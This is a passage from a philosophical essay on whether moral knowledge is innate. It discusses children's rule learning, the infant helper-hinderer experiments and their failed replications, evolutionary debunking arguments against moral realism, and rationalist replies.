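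If she had started out thinking the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, the same three examples would raise the probability of the narrow rule to 27/37, or about 73%. If her parents then scold her for not stopping her brother, she can drop the narrow rule, however confident she was in it, because it no longer fits.

The same reasoning could explain the distinction between means and side effects. Intentional harms are only some of the harms people knowingly cause. If all the examples a child sees are of intentional harm, she has reason to think the rule forbids only intentional harm.

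Nichols and his colleagues tested whether people learn rules in this way. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their paper, participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. When the examples showed someone actively causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions with similar effects, but not to cases where someone merely failed to prevent such an outcome.

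In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example in these experiments was enough for participants to infer that the rule covered only what people do, not what they allow. One example doesn't fully explain this inference, since in the carpet case one violation would raise the probability of the narrow rule to only 75%. The participants had probably expected a narrow rule from the start.

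A nativist can say that this expectation is innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it, because most of the rules they come across forbid actions. They call such an expectation an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who finds that each of several bags of marbles contains only one colour will expect the next bag to contain only one colour too, and will guess that colour after taking out a single marble. Participants in the experiments had been learning rules for years, so their expectations could easily have come from experience. To find out whether any of it is innate, researchers would need to test children who have learned very few rules.

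### What the learner must already have

A child who learns this way must already have some abilities and expectations. To think of both rules about paint and compare them, the girl must understand the difference between doing something and letting it happen. To learn the distinction between means and side effects, she must also be able to tell what other people intend. She needs some idea of how likely each rule is before she sees any examples, and she has to understand that her parents' objections are evidence of a rule, not merely signs of a bad mood.

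To reach the figure of 96%, she also has to assume that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. Parents may object to paint-flicking more often because they notice it more often. If they objected only to paint-flicking, whichever rule they had in mind, the three examples would be equally likely under both rules, and the girl should still think each rule has a 50% chance of being right.

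None of these requirements is specific to morality, since a child needs the same abilities to learn the rules of a board game. Nichols therefore describes the learning procedures as general-purpose in *Rational Rules* (2021). If he is right, children are born with many mental abilities but do not need an innate moral grammar.

His account has some trouble with the trolley cases, however. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. A child who hears adults complain about these gets plenty of evidence that rules can be broad, and a complete theory must explain how she learns which ones are. A narrow rule against killing would not be enough either. If it forbade only intentional killing, it would let a driver hurrying home run over a pedestrian he could see, as long as he did not want her dead, and nobody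 accepts that. People allow the bystander to divert the trolley because it saves five lives, so they must also have learned, or been born with, some idea of when a good result is important enough to justify a harmful side effect.

This difficulty supports Mikhail's complaint that his critics make the child's task look too simple. Nichols and his colleagues have plausibly explained how children could learn a distinction that Mikhail thought they could not, but they have not explained how children learn the rest of his legal code, such as when self-defence or provocation excuses a blow. Nativists, however, have not shown that every one of these rules is beyond ordinary learning.

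### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had little time to learn, so evidence that they make moral judgements would strengthen the case for nativism. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that kept trying and failing to climb a steep hill. A second puppet, the Helper, pushed it up, and a third, the Hinderer, pushed it down. Once the infants had lost interest in the show, the experimenters offered them the Helper and the Hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper.

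Critics suggested that the infants just liked bouncing, because the climber bounced after the Helper had pushed it to the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and found that the infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, a cue that would help them understand that it was trying to get up the hill.

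Other laboratories have had difficulty getting the same results. Hamlin and Wynn reported in 2011 that 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate this, each with a different team of experimenters. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill study with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper, the number expected by chance.

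The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the Helper. Of those who instead saw characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. In the original study by Hamlin, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, 26 of 28 infants (93%) had chosen the Helper. The effect in the hill study is therefore either much smaller than it first appeared or absent at this age.

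Researchers have not abandoned the idea that infants prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) tested 24 infants over video calls, using a different show in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. Afterwards, the infants looked at the helpful rabbit for about 10 seconds on average and at the unhelpful one for about 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one. The paper also cites meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, as evidence that infants' overall preference for helpers is robust even when the failed replications are included.

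The preference was fragile, however. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other was always consistent. Only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and only one of three analyses showed a reliable preference. The infants did not seem to notice when the rabbit changed its behaviour. When the inconsistent act came first instead of last, Woo and colleagues found no evidence that infants could tell which rabbit was more helpful.

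Together, these studies give some support to the view that infants prefer helpers in certain situations by the end of their first year. They are weak evidence that this preference is innate, because an eleven-month-old has already spent most of a year with people who help her. Even if the preference is innate, it may not be a moral judgement. Hamlin has argued that infant research shows that "at least some aspects of human morality are innate". She defines a moral sense as a tendency to see some actions and individuals as good and deserving of reward, and others as bad and deserving of punishment. But an infant could look at the helpful rabbit because she likes it, or because helpful companions are useful, without thinking that the other rabbit deserves anything.

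### Why an inborn tendency is not yet knowledge

A commenter on Lopez's post argued that moral realists should hope that nativism is true. He imagined an ancient Israelite whose society stoned people to death for adultery. If she had learned all her morality from that society, she would know its law, but she would also believe that the victims deserved to die and would have no way to discover her mistake. He concluded that people can correct their societies only if they have a moral sense shared by the whole species.

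People sometimes correct the morality they have learned without any obvious help from an innate moral sense. May gives the example of Americans who already loved and respected a relative or friend when that person came out as gay. They had to ask how they could accept this person's relationship and condemn others just like it, and many changed their minds because they noticed that their beliefs conflicted. A nativist can reply that the beliefs they started from were partly inborn. But a moral sense shared by the whole species would not have been enough to save the Israelite from her mistake, because the people who wrote the law she lived under would have been born with it too.

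The comparison with language is less helpful to a realist, who thinks everyone could be wrong about a moral truth. Competent English speakers can't all be wrong about whether a sentence is grammatical, because there is no fact beyond their shared judgment for them to get wrong. Suppose Mikhail is right that human beings are born ready to judge that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This would explain why most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce, think that pushing him would be just as justified as pulling the switch. If they are right, the doctrine of double effect is false, and the inborn tendency Mikhail describes leads people to a mistaken moral judgment.

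## Evolutionary arguments against inborn moral knowledge

If people are born with moral beliefs, or with tendencies that lead to them, natural selection is the most likely explanation. Selection preserves whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce. Many true beliefs about cliffs do this by helping people avoid falls. It is much less obvious that an ancestor who was wrong about an objective moral truth would have left fewer children. Inborn moral beliefs may therefore fail Carruthers's test for knowledge, which requires beliefs to come from a process that tends to produce true ones.

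A sceptic can therefore turn the argument for innate moral knowledge against the realist who offers it:

1. If people know any objective moral truths, that knowledge is ultimately inborn.
2. Natural selection supplied whatever moral beliefs are inborn, without regard to whether they were true.
3. Beliefs that come from such a source are not knowledge.
4. So people do not know any objective moral truths.

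Philosophers call these arguments evolutionary debunking arguments, and the people who make them debunkers. The more thoroughly a realist has ruled out teaching, experience and reasoning as sources of moral knowledge, the less she has to fall back on if the inborn source proves unreliable. A theistic account like that of A Christian Philosophy could reject the second step and say that God gave people their moral beliefs, perhaps by guiding evolution, but this assumes much more than that morality is objective.

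### The Darwinian dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives the best-known version. Street begins with judgements that people in most times and places have shared, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped us deserves help in return. People could have believed instead that a kindness is a reason to injure whoever did it. She thinks evolution explains why hardly anyone does, because creatures with such values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

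Street thinks our ancestors inherited "basic evaluative tendencies", unreflective feelings that a situation calls for a certain response. A bird may feel something of the kind when it feeds its chicks. Much later, when people could put judgements into words and question them, these tendencies influenced which judgements they made. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt called upon to kill other males' offspring, and she expects that our considered moral views would have been different. She does not claim that anyone inherits the judgement that we ought to return favours. Differences between people on such matters probably have more to do with culture and upbringing than with genes.

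A realist must say whether these evolutionary pressures had anything to do with the moral truth. If they did not, Street argues, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because there are far more wrong places to land than right ones. Street concludes that most of our value judgements would probably be mistaken. She considers the reply that people can correct their values by reflecting, but thinks that reflection only tests some value judgements against others shaped by the same pressures.

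If the pressures did instead have something to do with the truth, the obvious suggestion is that our ancestors did better because they could recognise moral truths. Street treats this "tracking account" as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival. On the rival account, value judgements link circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Parents who judged that they should care for their children cared for them, so more of those children survived, whether or not the judgement was true.

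She prefers this rival for three reasons. It is simpler, since it does without independent moral truths. It is clearer, because it explains how making these judgements helped our ancestors, whereas irreducibly normative truths pose no physical danger, so it is unclear how detecting them would have helped. It also explains what the tracking account does not, such as why people are so inclined to favour their own group over outsiders, even though many decide on reflection that this is wrong.

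The example of outsiders is the weakest part of the case. Our eyes evolved to show us what is around us but still produce illusions, so a moral sense that tracked the truth could also make mistakes about outsiders. The other two reasons are harder to answer, especially for a non-naturalist who thinks moral facts have no effects. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the main objections to the tracking account all fail. Other realists look for a relation between selection and moral truth that does not involve tracking.

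Naturalists seem better placed to defend tracking. If goodness is Boyd's cluster of things that satisfy human needs, an ancestor who could recognise it might well have had more children. Street replies that this does not remove the difficulty. A naturalist who is a strict realist must say that goodness would still be that cluster even if we had evolved to value something very different. Such a naturalist then has to explain how we, having evolved to value this cluster, know that it is the right one. Peter Railton's view avoids the problem. He holds that a person's own good is roughly what she would want herself to want if fully informed. But her good would then change if her attitudes changed enough, so Street does not count his view as realist.

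She concludes that realism is false. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that evolved creatures get many of them right.

### The Napoleon pill

Richard Joyce published a related argument the same year in his book *The Evolution of Morality*. According to Behme's review of the same title, Joyce first asks whether morality is innate and then, assuming it is, what follows for moral realism and scepticism.

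Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, summarise Joyce's hypothesis about the capacity to make moral judgements, whatever their content. Cheating often brings immediate benefits, although cooperating is better in the long run. Someone who feels strongly that keeping her word is a duty is better at resisting the temptation to cheat than someone who merely expects honesty to benefit her eventually. Joyce suggests that selection favoured a moral sense for this reason. His explanation does not depend on any moral truths, and he concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified.

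Joyce's best-known example, which Hanson (2017) quotes in full in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, involves one pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and another that makes them believe that he won. A woman who has always believed that he lost discovers beyond doubt that she believes it because someone once slipped her the first pill. Joyce says that she should no longer trust her belief. She should not start believing that Napoleon won, however, since the pill has nothing to do with what happened at Waterloo.

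Someone whose belief about history was caused by a drug can take an antidote and then check the belief in a history book. If moral knowledge has only an inborn source, nobody can do anything similar for a moral belief.

### The causal premise and the epistemic premise

Levy and Levy set out the common structure of these arguments in a form adapted from the philosopher Guy Kahane. The causal premise is that natural selection explains our moral beliefs. The epistemic premise is that natural selection does not track objective moral truth. The conclusion is that our moral beliefs are unjustified, at least if they are supposed to be about objective moral truths.

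A small calculation shows why the epistemic premise matters. Suppose that someone has no idea whether it is wrong to break promises, so she gives the claim even odds of being true. Then she notices that she has a strong conviction that it is wrong. The effect this should have on her depends on how likely she was to have the conviction in each case:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the conviction if the claim is true ÷ chance of the conviction if it is false)

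Consider a person who starts with even odds that a moral claim is true and then counts her conviction as evidence. If she would have a 90% chance of holding the conviction if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if selection would have given her the conviction with a 90% chance in either case, the ratio of the two chances is 1, so the odds remain even and her conviction is no evidence for the claim.

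It also isn't evidence that she is wrong. Hanson compares the situation to learning that a card drawn from a pack is a heart. The chance that it is an ace is still 1 in 13. Debunkers sometimes argue that our moral beliefs are probably false because so many others were possible, but that would have been just as worrying before anyone had heard of evolution.

The epistemic premise, if true, is therefore an undercutting defeater, which takes away support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. How much this matters depends on what other support the belief has. Someone with a separate argument for keeping promises can go on believing that she should keep them, but someone who relied only on an inborn conviction no longer has any support for that belief.

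### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Philosophers disagree about which general principle explains why the woman who took the pill should doubt her belief, and whether it applies to morality.

One proposed requirement for knowledge is sensitivity, meaning that a person would not hold the belief if it were false. Caring for their children would have helped our ancestors have more surviving children whether or not they had an objective duty to provide that care. Our belief in such a duty therefore looks insensitive. However, many realists think that the basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If they are right, the belief could not be false, so it passes the test automatically. But this does little to show that the belief is knowledge, because someone who accepts a true theorem on a coin toss passes in the same way.

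Another test is safety, which requires that a person could not easily have gone wrong by forming her belief as she did. The coin-tosser fails this test, because the coin could easily have led her to reject the theorem. Debunkers often quote Darwin's suggestion that if people lived like bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". But Hanson points out that such tests concern only situations fairly close to the actual one, and a world in which people evolved like bees is very remote. A realist could therefore say that our basic moral beliefs are safe, since we could not easily have had different ones. She would still have to assume that these beliefs are true, because if they are false and moral truths are necessary, we are wrong in all the nearby situations too.

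Perhaps a belief must instead have some explanatory connection to the facts it is about. Hanson quotes an example from Matthew Bedke in which a woman is convinced that goblins who cannot affect the physical world are at war around her. A brain scan shows that a tumour is causing her conviction. Since the full explanation of her belief doesn't involve goblins, she ought to give it up. According to Sinclair's *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology* (2018), Joyce has more recently argued along these lines that we have no believable account of how moral facts could explain our moral judgements. Sinclair replies that this depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that reasonable assumptions allow for at least a partial account.

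The requirement that moral facts cause our moral beliefs resembles Gilbert Harman's argument that we can explain why someone judges burning a cat to be wrong without assuming any moral facts. But a strict version of the requirement would also count against arithmetic, because numbers don't cause our beliefs about them.

In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) argues that Joyce relied on a causal principle most philosophers reject and that Street never stated her principle clearly. He bases his own debunking argument on calibrationism, the view that evidence about how reliable we are should affect what we believe. On this view, a belief loses its justification if independent evidence suggests that the faculty that produced it is unreliable.

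For Koon, evidence that a doubted faculty is reliable must be independent of that faculty. In one of his examples, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He would be mistaken to conclude from this that the drug hasn't affected him, because he has reason to doubt his eyesight. Koon thinks realists make the same mistake when they rely on moral intuitions to show that the moral sense is reliable.

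Koon also imagines aliens called Transarcturians, who refuse to enter certain regions of their planet. When human explorers ask why, the aliens answer that the regions are forbidden, as anyone can see. The explorers find large deposits of lead there and work out that it was once radioactive thorium, which would have caused mutations in the aliens' eggs and sperm. Natural selection had apparently given the aliens an aversion to these places, and they experience this aversion as a duty. Koon thinks it obvious that the aliens should stop believing in this duty once they hear the explanation, and he challenges realists to say why human morality is any different.

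Koon's principle applies only when there is independent evidence that a faculty is unreliable, so it does not lead to doubt about everything. It does not require independent proof that a faculty is reliable, which nobody could give for the five senses as a whole. Independent checks can also show that a faculty with a suspicious history is reliable. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have designed us for it, but we can check that we read correctly by asking other people what a message says. Koon thinks we have no such check on the moral sense, because science cannot confirm basic moral claims. Anyone who argues that moral knowledge must be inborn already largely agrees with him. But he admits that the demand for independence is the least secure part of his argument, and that Thomas Kelly and others have plausible views that do without it.

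### Vavova's objection

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that no such principle will get debunkers the conclusion they want. Selection favors beliefs for being useful rather than true, whether they are about tigers or morality, but our beliefs about tigers are fine because the useful ones are generally true. To show that we are probably mistaken about morality, a debunker must add that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones. Vavova calls this premise Gap.

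Most people will accept Gap. Having as many babies as possible might spread a person's genes, for example, but nobody has a duty to do it. But the claim that nobody has this duty is a moral judgement, and so is any other reason for accepting Gap. Vavova asks whether the debunker will allow moral judgements into the discussion.

If the debunker allows moral assumptions, a realist may assume that pain is bad and survival is good. Since selection inclined us to believe these things, it led us to some important moral truths, which she can use to correct our other moral beliefs. If no moral assumptions are allowed, nobody is entitled to an opinion about what the moral truths are, so nobody can tell whether they differ from the evolutionarily useful beliefs. Vavova compares this to being asked how likely two sealed boxes are to hold the same sort of thing without being told anything about either.

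A debunker might compare evolution to drawing a name from a hat containing the names of all 45 American presidents to find out who was the nineteenth. Someone who knew no history could still see that this method would probably give her the wrong answer. Vavova replies that this person can see this only because she knows a good deal about the subject, including that the right answer has no influence on which slip she picks. The debunker can't assume that moral truth is equally unconnected with evolution, because that is what she is trying to prove.

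The debunker could demand that we show our moral beliefs are right, without relying on anything in dispute, instead of trying to show that they are wrong. But nobody can meet that demand for any large class of beliefs, so it would threaten belief in tables and chairs as much as belief in duties. The demand also doesn't depend on any claim about evolution.

Koon disagrees that we need to know something about a subject before we can doubt our reliability in it. He describes a man, Pete, who has never heard of morphic resonance fields. A physicist hands him a clicking black box and says it detects them. Pete later learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome and threw it out because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop trusting the box, even though he still has no idea what a morphic resonance field is. Koon argues that things made for one purpose are usually useless for others. The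 heart pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic, and a faculty that evolved to make us cooperate is unlikely to be good at finding moral truths.

Pete clearly shouldn't trust the box, but this may be because he no longer has reason to believe the physicist. The general rule about purposes is a better argument. It works for a task picked at random, because most tasks have little to do with pumping blood. However, it is a moral question whether finding out what is right has equally little to do with cooperating. Koon says we link the two only because our moral sense tells us to, and he may be right. But if we set the moral sense aside completely, we have no more reason to think the tasks are unrelated than to think they are related.

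Vavova therefore has a strong reply to the claim that evolution shows our moral beliefs are probably mistaken. She does not claim to have shown that they are true or reliable. Her reply would let a person keep an inborn moral belief, but it would not make that belief knowledge.

### What natural selection needs to have supplied

Many contributors to this debate have taken for granted the causal premise that evolution explains our moral beliefs. Levy and Levy think this is a mistake, because debunking arguments owe much of their force to the claim that science supports them. If evolution only *might* explain our moral beliefs, the argument is not very different from older kinds of scepticism.

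They find Joyce's hypothesis doubtful. People need to resist temptation for many purposes besides cooperation, such as storing food for the winter. By Joyce's reasoning, selection should also have given us a special sense of what is prudent and of what the evidence supports. The argument would then cast doubt on the belief that we ought to follow the evidence, which debunkers themselves rely on.

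Levy and Levy also question whether all human beings have a distinct moral sense. Like Dwyer, Joyce relied on evidence that young children everywhere separate moral rules from conventions. Later studies found that people disagree about which rules are moral. When Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues described a man having sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking it, Brazilians tended to call this immoral, while Americans found it revolting but only unconventional. Some researchers have found that the distinction does not appear until the late teens. A rule against such a private act also has little to do with resisting the temptation to cheat one's neighbours.

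Dale (2022) writes in *The evolution of moral belief* that Jessica Isserow and several others who have examined the evidence also conclude that it does not support the debunker. Dale thinks they set too high a standard for the evidence. He defends a model from Chandra Sripada in which people inherit a general ability to acquire norms of every kind, along with biases that make them more likely to adopt some norms than others.

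His main example is incest. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in groups. Nobody told them to avoid one another as partners, but they hardly ever married or had sex within their group. The usual explanation is that people have an inborn aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with, which normally keeps them from mating with relatives. Dale thinks this aversion makes every society more likely to adopt some rule against incest, and that local history determines the details. Some Bedouin groups encourage marriage between first cousins, while other peoples forbid marriage to anyone in the tribe.

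Dale says that almost all recorded societies have a moral norm against incest, but fewer than half of the societies in the survey Prinz cited had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. Still, some exceptions are consistent with the model, because a bias only makes a rule more likely.

Dale accepts that his model supports only the weaker causal premise that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. He contrasts this with Street's view that selection shaped the specific content of our beliefs, but he overstates the contrast, because Street also held that we inherit tendencies rather than judgements. A debunking argument does not require innate beliefs. According to Koon, it requires only that selection inclined us to accept two very general ideas, that other people's lives matter and that we should sometimes act against our own interests. If those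 lose their justification, so does most of the rest of morality.

Koon doubts that an evolutionary argument against realism would work if children instead acquire morality entirely through general abilities to learn and reason. A realist who thinks that people learn or reason their way to moral truths can therefore question the causal premise, and present evidence gives her good grounds to do so. Someone who argues for innate moral knowledge can hardly do the same, because she already believes that the crucial part of it is inborn. She can dispute only whether natural selection produced it.

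### Explaining a population and explaining a person

Hanson raises a different objection, that the causal premise is ambiguous. It may be about individuals, meaning that natural selection caused each of us to have the moral beliefs we have. Or it may be about the population, meaning that selection explains why many people have these beliefs and few have others.

An example from Elliott Sober shows the difference. All the children in a class can read at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admission rule explains why the class has no weaker readers, but not how any particular child learned to read. Hanson thinks natural selection usually explains traits the way the admission rule does. When biologists say natural selection explains why giraffes have long necks, they mean that animals with longer necks had more offspring, until no short-necked ones were left.

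The pill, by contrast, caused one woman to have one belief. Hanson argues that the debunker needs a claim of that kind, about what caused an individual's belief, but has evidence only for a claim about the population. Suppose a magazine employs only economists who are predicting a recession. Its hiring policy has nothing to do with whether a recession is coming, but each economist may have excellent reasons for expecting one.

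The same distinction affects the argument that we would have had monstrous beliefs if evolution had gone differently. Hanson replies that in that case we probably wouldn't have existed. Other creatures would have had those beliefs, and it is not clear why their possible mistakes should count against us. Some philosophers of biology, including Karen Neander, think selection does help to explain the traits of individuals, because it determined which genes were available to make them. Hanson answers that even if this is right, selection helps only by explaining how common a trait is, which still leaves open how each person came to have her beliefs.

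Koon's aliens are a difficult case for this view. Selection explains their belief in forbidden regions the same way it explains long necks, yet it seems they should give up the belief when they learn where it came from.

Hanson's distinction is most useful to a realist who thinks that each person can reach her moral beliefs in some respectable way of her own, as the economists did. A defender of inborn moral knowledge has ruled out the obvious ways, experience and reasoning. On her view, a child has her basic moral beliefs because she inherited genes that lead to them. Those genes began as mutations in some distant ancestor, and moral facts presumably did not cause the mutations. Hanson points out that, consistent with the theory of evolution, selection could have favoured a genuine ability to discern moral facts. But it is hard to say how this ability would work without experience or reasoning.

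## The reply that reason reaches moral truth by itself

Moral rationalists can answer both the argument for inborn moral knowledge and the debunking argument that turns it against realists. They think people are born with a general power of reasoning, which natural selection favoured for other uses, and use it to discover moral truths much as they discover mathematical ones. People can prove theorems about prime numbers, even though proving them didn't help their ancestors have more children. If people can reason their way to moral truths as well, then moral knowledge doesn't have to be inborn, and people may have it even though natural selection shaped their feelings.

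Locke had already compared morality with geometry in this way. Recent rationalists disagree about which moral beliefs reason can support, and their critics doubt that reason can support any without the feelings we evolved to have.

### Reflection that outgrows its origins

A belief can depend on something unrelated to its truth and still be knowledge. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, gives the example of someone who believes that the table in front of her is red. She believes this partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever colour the table was. But her eyes also respond to the colour, so she knows it is red.

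William FitzPatrick, who disagreed with Rosen about blame, thinks evolution plays a similarly limited part in our moral beliefs. In *Debunking evolutionary debunking of ethical realism* (2015), he argues that biology does not show that natural selection produced nearly all of our moral intuitions. He thinks selection gave people the raw materials for moral thought, and that they have since trained themselves to use them well, as they have in mathematics and philosophy. He calls this autonomous reflection.

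People who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls, for instance, say that it is cruel and unjust and that it deprives the girls of important goods on arbitrary grounds. FitzPatrick thinks that morally competent people believe the practice is wrong because they recognise that these features make it wrong. On his view, the wrongness itself helps to explain the belief. He thinks that realists probably can't save their position if they concede that moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs.

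In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, Shafer-Landau (2012) credits Derek Parfit, another defender of objective moral truths, with a related point. Even if a belief would have helped our ancestors survive, it doesn't follow that we hold it *because* it helped them. Someone might believe that agony is bad simply because she knows what agony is like.

Debunkers also rely on autonomous reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that "genetic algorithms" underlie moral and religious reflection, but assumed that his own thinking about biology and religion was free of them. If people can think independently about biology, debunkers need a reason to believe they can't do so about morality.

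FitzPatrick adds that people must have used their evolved faculties in many new ways, because moral views vary so much. This variety suggests that selection did not fix our moral beliefs in detail. But it is awkward for a realist, because beliefs that contradict one another cannot all be true. If reflection produced them all, it has often led people to false beliefs.

### Beliefs that did our ancestors no good

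Shafer-Landau considers a more direct reply. Debunkers usually conclude that evolution produced a moral belief because the belief would have helped our ancestors have more surviving children. By the same standard, evolution probably did not produce beliefs that would not have helped in this way. Shafer-Landau's examples include the beliefs that we should be kind to small animals, care about distant peoples and future generations, and speak truth to power. If we can trust some of these, we can use them to check the rest of our moral beliefs.

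A debunker can answer that selection produced these beliefs indirectly. It may have favoured sympathy because sympathy helped people raise children and keep friends, and people may then have extended it to mice and foreigners. Shafer-Landau accepts that this is possible, but he points out that nobody has shown it for every such belief. He also warns that the debunkers' view becomes untestable if they insist on an evolutionary explanation even for beliefs that seem to have been useless or harmful.

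He also argues that people may be able to overcome inherited biases, since some have overcome a lifetime of teaching. Before the American Civil War, some white Southerners came to oppose slavery although their whole society taught them to accept it. The example shows that a strong influence need not be decisive. But these Southerners could draw on other moral beliefs, such as that people should not suffer for someone else's profit, and a debunker will ask where those beliefs came from.

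Michael Huemer's revisionary intuitionism requires giving up more of our moral intuitions. He is suspicious of any that evolution may have influenced, and he looks for others that seem free of its influence. Shafer-Landau reports that Huemer gives six examples in *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), all purely formal. One is that when one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. It is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured this intuition for its effect on family life.

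Such principles can expose mistakes. Suppose a woman thinks that saving a child is better than saving a painting, that saving the painting is better than saving a dog, and that saving the dog is better than saving the child. By Huemer's principle, at least one of these judgements is false. But she can't work out from the principle which one is false, and she would satisfy it equally well if she ranked the painting first and the child last. Shafer-Landau objects on these grounds that formal principles cannot support any particular moral view over its rivals, even when combined with non-moral facts.

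Some formal principles are also open to dispute. Another of Huemer's examples is that if it is wrong to do *x* and wrong to do *y*, then it is wrong to do both. Suppose two drugs would each kill a patient if taken alone but would cure her if taken together. A doctor who gives her both does nothing wrong. Huemer could reply that the wrong act is giving one drug without the other, but working this out takes more care than the principle seemed to need.

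### Whether universal benevolence survives

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that at least one substantial moral principle survives the evolutionary argument. They start from a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick never solved, which is how to decide between two principles that he thought reason supports. The principle of prudence tells each of us to aim at our own good over our whole life, and the principle of universal benevolence tells us to promote the good of everyone. As The Philosophers' Magazine points out in a review of their later book, there will always be cases in which a person cannot follow both. For instance, a woman might have to choose between a comfortable retirement and paying for operations that would save the sight of a hundred strangers.

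In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) use evolution to decide between prudence and universal benevolence. They argue that selection would have favoured ancestors who looked after themselves and their families, so the appeal of prudence may be only a product of selection. It would not have favoured ancestors who cared as much about strangers on the other side of the world as about their own children. They conclude that the appeal of universal benevolence must come from something else, which they think is reason, and that benevolence therefore prevails over prudence.

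Guy Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that this argument defeats itself. To promote everyone's good, as benevolence requires, we need to know what is good for people, and the most obvious answer includes not suffering. But the conviction that suffering is bad looks as much like a product of selection as anything in morality. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument against prudence works, it undermines that conviction too, but if the conviction can be defended, prudence may have a similar defence. Singer faced the same difficulty in earlier work, where he suggested that our evolutionary past did not produce the intuition that it is bad when someone is killed. Shafer-Landau finds this hard to believe, since an aversion to death is plainly useful.

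Universal benevolence gives very little guidance without some view about what is good for people. A Christian Philosophy's principle "do good and avoid evil" has the same defect. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that we know from our own experience that suffering is bad, however natural selection shaped us. But an egoist can use the same experience to support the view that she should avoid *her own* suffering.

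Other critics doubt that benevolence is free of evolutionary influence. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that debunking arguments threaten benevolence just as they threaten prudence. Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, contrasts the stability of utilitarian reasons with the vulnerability of egoistic ones, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion after taking account of disagreement among philosophers.

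### Truths built into moral concepts

If some moral claims are true because of what the words mean, people could know them without trusting any evolved feeling. Shafer-Landau suggested in 2012 that someone who understands what genocide and rape are, but sincerely denies that anything about them makes them wrong, is no longer talking about morality, whatever word she uses. He and Terence Cuneo developed the idea in 2014. As McKay describes their view, our moral beliefs have "fixed points", such as that cruelty is wrong, and these are conceptual truths. Part of the concept of wrongness is that it applies to whatever is cruel, much as part of the concept of a bachelor is that he is unmarried.

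McKay objects that conceptual truths do not tell us what exists. Anyone who understands the word "mermaid" knows that mermaids have tails, but not whether any exist. If wrongness is part of the concept of cruelty, then we have to know that an act is wrong before we can call it cruel. An act might resemble cruelty in every observable way but not be wrong.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that "cruel" just describes an act, for instance as causing pain for pleasure. Such acts certainly exist. But then, as with other thick terms, the description leaves open whether the act is wrong, so it is much less clear that "cruelty is wrong" is true by definition. McKay thinks nobody has managed to define moral concepts in purely descriptive terms.

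McKay also asks why error theorists, who believe that no moral claim is true, reject the fixed points even though they fully understand the concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that a conceptual truth need not be obvious to everyone who understands it. McKay thinks this reply fits difficult results in logic better than "cruelty is wrong", which nearly everyone accepts without proof.

A better explanation may be that the error theorist accepts that if anything is wrong, cruelty is, but denies that anything is wrong. Someone who doesn't believe in witches can likewise agree that if there are any, they cast spells. Understanding the concept is enough to establish the conditional claim, but a realist also needs to know that some things really are wrong.

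### What reflection starts from

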